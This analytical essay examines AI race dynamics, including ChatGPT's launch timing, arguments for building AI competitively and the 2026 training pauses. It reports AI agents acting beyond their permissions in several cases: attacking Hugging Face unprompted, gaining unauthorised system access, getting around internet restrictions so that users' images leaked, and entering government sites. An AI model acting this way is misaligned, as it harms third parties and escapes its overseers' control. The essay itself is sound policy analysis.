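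Anthropic may have sped up OpenAI simply by existing. But removing Anthropic from history doesn't remove its founders. Reuters describes Amodei as one of the people responsible for the core technology behind ChatGPT. Had he and his colleagues stayed at OpenAI, they might have helped it build stronger models sooner or persuaded it to hold them back. As in the example of President Nixon and Cuba, removing Anthropic changes too many other things for us to know whether AI would have developed more slowly. We can more safely say that Anthropic's unreleased chatbot brought OpenAI's launch forward.

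**The rumour** is the easiest candidate to remove, since one conversation might have gone differently. It explains the date better than anything else does, but like the attack on Pleiku, it is a weaker explanation of why the event happened at all. Without it, Claude would still have existed and dozens of people would still have known about it, so another rumour could have reached Altman a few weeks later.

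The state of the technology explains why two companies had chatbots in the same year, but not why ChatGPT launched in November, since Anthropic had Claude ready by the summer and didn't release it then. Capable models made a chatbot boom possible, and probably likely within a year or two, but a company still had to decide to release a chatbot.

If Reuters' sources are right, Anthropic drove OpenAI at this step, and OpenAI then drove Google. Anthropic and OpenAI could each have had this effect without wanting a race. Amodei held Claude back to avoid one, and OpenAI told its staff to treat ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview".

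### How much later

If the rumour had not reached Altman in November 2022 and OpenAI had waited, how much later would a chatbot have alarmed Google in the same way? The probabilities below are judgements based on the published accounts.

| What might have happened | Delay | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Another rumour makes OpenAI launch around the new year | About 1 month | 20% |
| OpenAI launches with GPT-4 in March 2023 | About 3½ months | 55% |
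| OpenAI's plan slips to the summer | About 7 months | 20% |
| OpenAI drops the plan, and nobody else launches until late 2023 | About 12 months | 5% |

The average delay is about four months, and the actual delay would probably have been between one and seven. March deserves the most weight because OpenAI had considered releasing then and because GPT-4 came out that month. But OpenAI had only considered that date, and some employees thought even the November product was unfinished, so a later release was quite possible.

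Anthropic also released Claude in March 2023, but that date is a poor guide to when Anthropic would have replaced OpenAI. Amodei said he had waited because he didn't want to start a race, and that reason was much weaker once ChatGPT had started one. Without ChatGPT, Anthropic might have kept holding Claude back.

If ChatGPT had launched four months later, everything after it would not necessarily have come four months later too. A first chatbot based on GPT-4 would have been more impressive than ChatGPT was, and Google might have hurried even more. But investors' money would probably have arrived later. Reuters suggests that the AI boom might not have spread so quickly without the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. The ChatGPT episode supports this for early 2023, but one launch a few months early can't explain the pace of AI in 2026.

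### "If we don't build it, someone less careful will"

Developers who worry about AI often justify building it by saying that someone less careful would build it otherwise. Altman made a similar argument in his 2015 email to Musk about Google. The full argument has five premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. That developer would be less careful than we are.
3. By taking part, we can get there first or make the others more careful.
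4. Taking part won't speed up the others enough to cancel out the benefit.
5. We will still be careful when competition makes care expensive.

Anthropic's founders held two beliefs that support the first two premises. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that they thought models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without limit. They also thought that computing power alone would not give a model good values. If both beliefs are right, anyone with enough money and chips can build powerful AI, and a great deal depends on who does it. Murgia adds that the founders thought AI needed a more responsible steward than OpenAI.

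In the same interview, however, Amodei said his group had been "among the first believers" in scaling, and that the idea had since become much more widely accepted. This weakens the first premise for the early years, when it mattered most. If few people believed in scaling then, those who did were hard to replace. The premise was much stronger by 2023, partly because the models they built had helped convince others.

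The second premise can't be true for every company that relies on it, since they can't all be more careful than one another. Murgia writes that each AI company believes it should be trusted with the technology because its rival is flawed. A former Anthropic researcher gave her a less flattering explanation, beginning with "Hubris" and "Fear that the next guy will do it even worse". Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude is evidence that it was more careful than OpenAI in 2022. It doesn't show that Anthropic is still more careful, and the company's own opinion is weak evidence on that point.

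Good intentions aren't enough to establish the third premise, because starting a careful company doesn't stop a careless one from continuing, as OpenAI did after Amodei left. Anthropic could still improve the outcome by reaching the most powerful systems first, by publishing safety research that others use, or by setting an example. Setting an example didn't work in 2022, when OpenAI heard that Anthropic had an unreleased chatbot and responded by releasing its own. But that is only one case, and OpenAI may not have known why Anthropic was waiting.

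Critics have their best evidence against the fourth premise, because the ChatGPT episode suggests that an added competitor can speed up the others before it releases anything. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20 per cent if a careless developer is alone, and would be 10 per cent if a careful one won the race. If the careful developer enters and has an even chance of winning, the average risk falls to 15 per cent. But if the competition makes both developers hurry and adds more than 5 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the careful developer's entry makes disaster more likely overall.

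Those figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the calculation shows why a company can be right that it is more careful and still be wrong to enter. The balance can change as the field grows, because a second serious developer may add a great deal of pressure while an eleventh probably adds little. Anthropic's case for carrying on in 2026 is therefore stronger in this respect than its case for starting in 2021, although Anthropic itself helped to crowd the field.

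The fifth premise has become harder to defend since Anthropic weakened its pledge to withhold unsafe models and cited competitors as a reason. A defender could reply that a careful company has no influence if it falls far behind. That may be true, but the same reply would justify almost any later concession unless the company states a limit in advance.

### When replaceability is an excuse

Replaceability is a good excuse for an actor if someone else was ready to do the same thing, about as soon and about as carefully, for reasons unrelated to the actor. If any of these conditions fails, the actor is still responsible for the difference. On the estimate above, OpenAI can say that launching ChatGPT probably brought the reaction forward by months rather than years, but not that the launch changed nothing because another chatbot would have followed.

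A rival counts as an independent replacement for an actor only at the speed it would have had without that actor. If Reuters is right, OpenAI hurried in November 2022 because of Anthropic, so Anthropic couldn't have used that haste as proof that OpenAI would have moved just as fast without Anthropic.

Several companies can also truthfully make the excuse at the same time. This is the problem of several sufficient causes again, except that the causes would now act at different times. Suppose company A could release a dangerous model in January, B in February, C in April, and D, a company in another country, the following January.

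| Who holds back | First release | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | January | None |
| A alone | February | 1 month |
| B alone, or C alone | January | None |
| A and B | April | 3 months |
| A, B and C | The following January | 12 months |

B and C can each truthfully say that holding back alone would not delay the release, and A can say that it would delay it by only a month. Yet the three together could delay it by a year. Adding up the delays each company could cause alone gives one month, which understates their combined effect by eleven months.

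So the strength of the excuse depends on what the company is asked to do. It is reasonable when a critic asks B to stop alone, but weak when A and C offer to stop too, because they are the companies B expected to replace it. B could then justify refusing only by pointing to D, and it would need to show that D was really coming and that a year's delay was not worth having.

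## What happened when developers held back

We learn little about who sets the pace when a company speeds up, because we would expect companies to move fast whoever is driving the race. We can learn more when a company holds back. If others slow down because one company has, that company was helping to set their pace. Similarly, in Richardson's model, a cut by one rival lowers the other's effort only if the other is reacting to it. Anthropic and OpenAI each held back several times in 2026.

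### What each attribution predicts

Suppose that a leading American developer slows down, and that its rivals know about it and have time to change their plans.

| If this is true | We should expect |
|---|---|
| Beijing's ambitions force the United States to hurry | Other American companies keep going as long as Chinese ones do |
| Washington drives and Beijing responds | Chinese developers ease off only if the US government also eases its pressure |
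| American companies race one another | Other American companies ease off, whatever China does |
| One company sets the pace | The others ease off if that company slows, but hardly at all if another does |
| The structure drives everyone | The others carry on unless a rule binds them all |
| There are several races | Only developers with the same goal respond |

A rival could also respond by speeding up. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the size of the lead, the value of winning, the cost of losing control of AI, and doubts about whether there is a prize at all. The players may both pause, both race, or both want to pause but fear that the other won't. The leader may also pause while the laggard sprints to overtake it. In that case the pause would affect the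 laggard's speed, but anyone who looked only for slowing would miss the effect.

### The pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The pause covered its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company wrote that stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

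OpenAI's disclosure of the attack led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It stopped outside organisations from running cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly stopped running its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August, when the company described the changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Axios article *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) relies on the same post, so it isn't independent confirmation.

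Danger was a common cause of both pauses, so the fact that the two companies eased off in the same summer does not by itself show that they were racing. Both had had accidents, and OpenAI's disclosure served mainly as a warning to Anthropic, which would have had reason to act on it even if the two had not been competitors.

Other developers had little chance to respond, because both companies described their pauses mostly after they had ended. OpenAI announced the pause of its largest run while the run was still stopped, but restarted it ten days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

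Anthropic also revealed in August that it had frozen all changes to its main reinforcement-learning environments for about a month in April, after finding faults in them. It had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams had stopped developing most new features. Rivals who didn't know about these decisions could have reacted only to their effect on Anthropic's products.

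In the longest case, which began in February, Anthropic held back Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Amodei wrote in October that the company had waited until June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, during the delay. This is slight evidence that OpenAI's schedule didn't depend on Anthropic's, but OpenAI could have been reacting to what it knew about Mythos. It had responded to an unreleased Anthropic model before, in 2022.

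Holding back a product also doesn't stop a company from developing the next one. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that Anthropic suspended its latest models in June, the same month it opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations. The suspension frustrated customers, but Anthropic could have kept training new models throughout.

### OpenAI's autumn pause and the shelved model

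Later in September, after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI paused again, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* lists the breaches that preceded the pause. In one, an agent got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. In others, agents accessed government websites without permission. In early December, it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

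OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it. Cancelling a release sets a developer back more than delaying one by a few days, so this is fairly good evidence that OpenAI was willing to lose ground to its rivals, at least for a while.

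Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentions other possible reasons for the pauses, such as wanting to reduce spending before selling shares, shut out competitors, or cope with a lack of computing power. OpenAI was short of computing power in September. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because existing users were putting so much demand on Astra. A shortage might have made a pause easier to accept, but the security breaches explain the timing better.

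### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large dataset. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its security was not good enough by January. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

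This delay is a better test than the summer pauses because it didn't follow an accident, but it was only partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued, which would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic had released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

Tech Trenches fairly objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the registration statement it published on 26 October. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so the company probably did postpone something. Rivals could also have known about the delay from that disclosure, a month before Amodei's essay.

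Google didn't appear to slow down. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and said the last one ranked first on an index of coding agents. But Google must have built most of what it released before it could have learned of Anthropic's delay. The delay also hadn't changed what Anthropic was selling in November, because a model that begins pretraining that month would not be ready for customers until later. If Google did respond to the delay, the first sign would be a change in Google's training plans for 2027.

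### What the others did in the same weeks

Other developers' releases show a similar pattern. 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026) and Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic’s Opus 4.8* (2026) describe launches in August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold. Meta did postpone its Muse model, but ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to Meta's own safety and security worries. Zuckerberg also implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

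| Period in 2026 | Who held back | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic held back Mythos | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April |
| July and August | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training | SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and DeepSeek a test model on 21 August |
| September and October | OpenAI paused again and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Google began releasing Gemini 4, and Meta postponed Muse |
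| November and December | Anthropic postponed pretraining | Google released the last of four Gemini 4 models on 18 November |

Most of the pauses were too short to change rivals' plans, so they are weak evidence that developers never follow each other's restraint. American officials made a similar claim about the Soviet Union. We can compare a short pause with a longer one, using invented probabilities.

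| Type of pause | Chance that rivals visibly slow if the company drives them | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio if they slow | Likelihood ratio if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks, announced late | 6% | 4% | 1.5 | 0.98 |
| One year, announced in advance | 60% | 15% | 4 | 0.47 |

Someone who was initially 50 per cent confident that Anthropic was driving its rivals would be about 49 per cent confident after the rivals ignored the short pause, and 32 per cent confident after they ignored the long one. The events of 2026 were much more like the short pause.

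### Promises with conditions

A company that promises to slow down if its rivals do is claiming that their speed affects its own. Anthropic had pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing dangerous models. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause for that reason unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a related clause since April 2025, which lets the company adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

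These clauses give some support to the view that companies react to one another, although companies can also conveniently use rivals as an excuse for looser rules. We would learn more from seeing what each company did when its condition was or wasn't met.

Anthropic's policy suggests it should pause more readily when it is ahead. The November delay fits this, since Karpf thought in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race. But Amodei himself says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the lead may not have been significant. Any company also finds it easier to wait when it is winning.

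Anthropic had earlier pledged to slow down only if every rival did, which Tech Trenches dismissed as a pledge that "never has to be kept". If every company made the same pledge, they could all keep it while none slowed down. So the pledge doesn't test a company's willingness to slow down until its rivals do. The November delay is more informative because Anthropic didn't wait for anyone else. Its rivals' speed may limit how long it can pause, but evidently doesn't prevent every pause.

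### The calls to slow down, compared with conduct

In July 2026 senior employees of several AI companies signed an open letter that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked governments to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work unilaterally. These pauses don't refute the letter, because competitive pressure may still prevent a company that can pause for two weeks after an accident from pausing for a year.

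In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later was therefore consistent with his promise, but the essay alone is no evidence that the company slowed down. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assess it from inside. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the AI companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

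Altman replied that "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Siddiqui's article is good evidence that those discussions took place, because it appeared a day before the essay and described Altman raising a coordinated pause with his staff. OpenAI's conduct that month also matched his words, though its security breaches had left it with little choice.

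Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also endorsed the essay. Musk's SpaceX still planned to spend heavily on data centres in 2027, and Google released its Gemini 4 models. Both men may have felt unable to slow down alone, as the structural attribution implies, or they may have endorsed an idea that they expected would require nothing of them. How they acted under a rule that bound all the companies would help show which explanation is right.

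Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reports that Donald Trump answered the calls with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" OpenAI paused its training and Anthropic postponed its next run despite his refusal. This is some evidence that Washington doesn't force American companies to hurry. It doesn't test whether Washington makes Beijing hurry, because the US government didn't slow anything down.

In his second essay, Amodei proposed that Congress make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, exempting safety work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI, once it can improve itself, might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, while six waits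 of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published its own proposal for limits on how far AI should surpass people. OpenAI complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). If so, a company that wanted to match a rival's restraint might not know that the rival was holding back. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI didn't say who would verify the limits or propose any penalty for exceeding them.

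### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California, hoping to represent paying subscribers across the United States. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly agreed with Amodei on 12 September, the day he published his essay.

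The plaintiffs also cite the employees' July letter as an early sign of coordination. They complain that the companies chose "collective restraint" over "individual accountability". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

The suit adds little evidence about who drives the race, because it relies mostly on public statements. The plaintiffs argue that AI would advance faster under competition than under the alleged agreement, a claim that resembles the view that American companies race one another. But their case depends on this claim, and Google's autumn releases suggest that any agreement had little effect.

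Legal risk also makes it harder to interpret a company's failure to slow down. Suppose Google wants to slow down because Anthropic has. If it did so shortly after endorsing Amodei's essay, the plaintiffs could present the slowdown as proof of an agreement. In the example of a year-long pause, suppose that fear of a lawsuit halves the chance that a reacting company slows, from 60 to 30 per cent, and leaves the other figure unchanged. The likelihood ratio for not slowing then rises from 0.47 to 0.82, so we would learn much less from the absence of a response.

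The suit also gives a company that slows down a reason to say it decided alone. We should therefore be a little more sceptical when a company attributes a delay entirely to its own safety standards, though the claim may still be true.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before starting work. A waiver would make it easier to tell whether companies keep going because they are racing or because they fear being sued.

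### A better test

A stronger test would need a longer pause, announced in advance, and a record of what rivals had planned before they heard about it. It could work as follows:

1. Outside evaluators ask each company for its plans for the next year, including the start of each large training run and the computing power set aside for it. They keep the plans secret from the other companies.
2. One company commits to a six-month pause in training more capable models. It draws the starting date by lot, so that the pause doesn't follow an accident or coincide with a finished model.
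3. The company announces the pause, and evaluators inside it confirm that the training has stopped.
4. The evaluators compare what each rival does with the plan it submitted.

Plans often slip for ordinary reasons, so the evaluators would need to know how late each company usually runs. If a rival's training runs normally start four weeks late and now start seven weeks late, the pause might account for about three weeks of the delay. A single difference that small could be chance, but the same difference across several rivals would be harder to dismiss. A rival that started early might be trying to overtake the company that paused. Repeating the test with a different company pausing would show whether one company affects its rivals more than the others do.

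To check the pause, evaluators would need access to the company's systems to see how it was using its chips, and some companies may be unwilling to allow this. The New Indian Express notes that, from the outside, a data centre training a new model looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. The 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests avoided a similar problem by banning only explosions that other countries could detect from a distance.

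Chinese developers would probably not give their plans to American evaluators. Researchers would have to rely on chip purchases, data centre sizes and release dates instead, so the test would provide weaker evidence about whether American companies drive Chinese ones.

It would also be hard to find a developer willing to volunteer. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", and a company that waited six months could lose its entire lead. The waiting period he wants Congress to impose would be easier to arrange. Because it would slow every American frontier developer at once, it could show whether a common rule works and whether Chinese developers respond, but not which American company had been setting the pace.

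The delay already under way allows a smaller test. METR could check whether Anthropic begins pretraining in January, if its access extends that far. Google and OpenAI could give their own evaluators the training plans they had before 26 October, when Anthropic first disclosed the delay. If those plans changed after the disclosure for no other apparent reason, that would be better evidence of a reaction to the delay than anything the companies have published so far.
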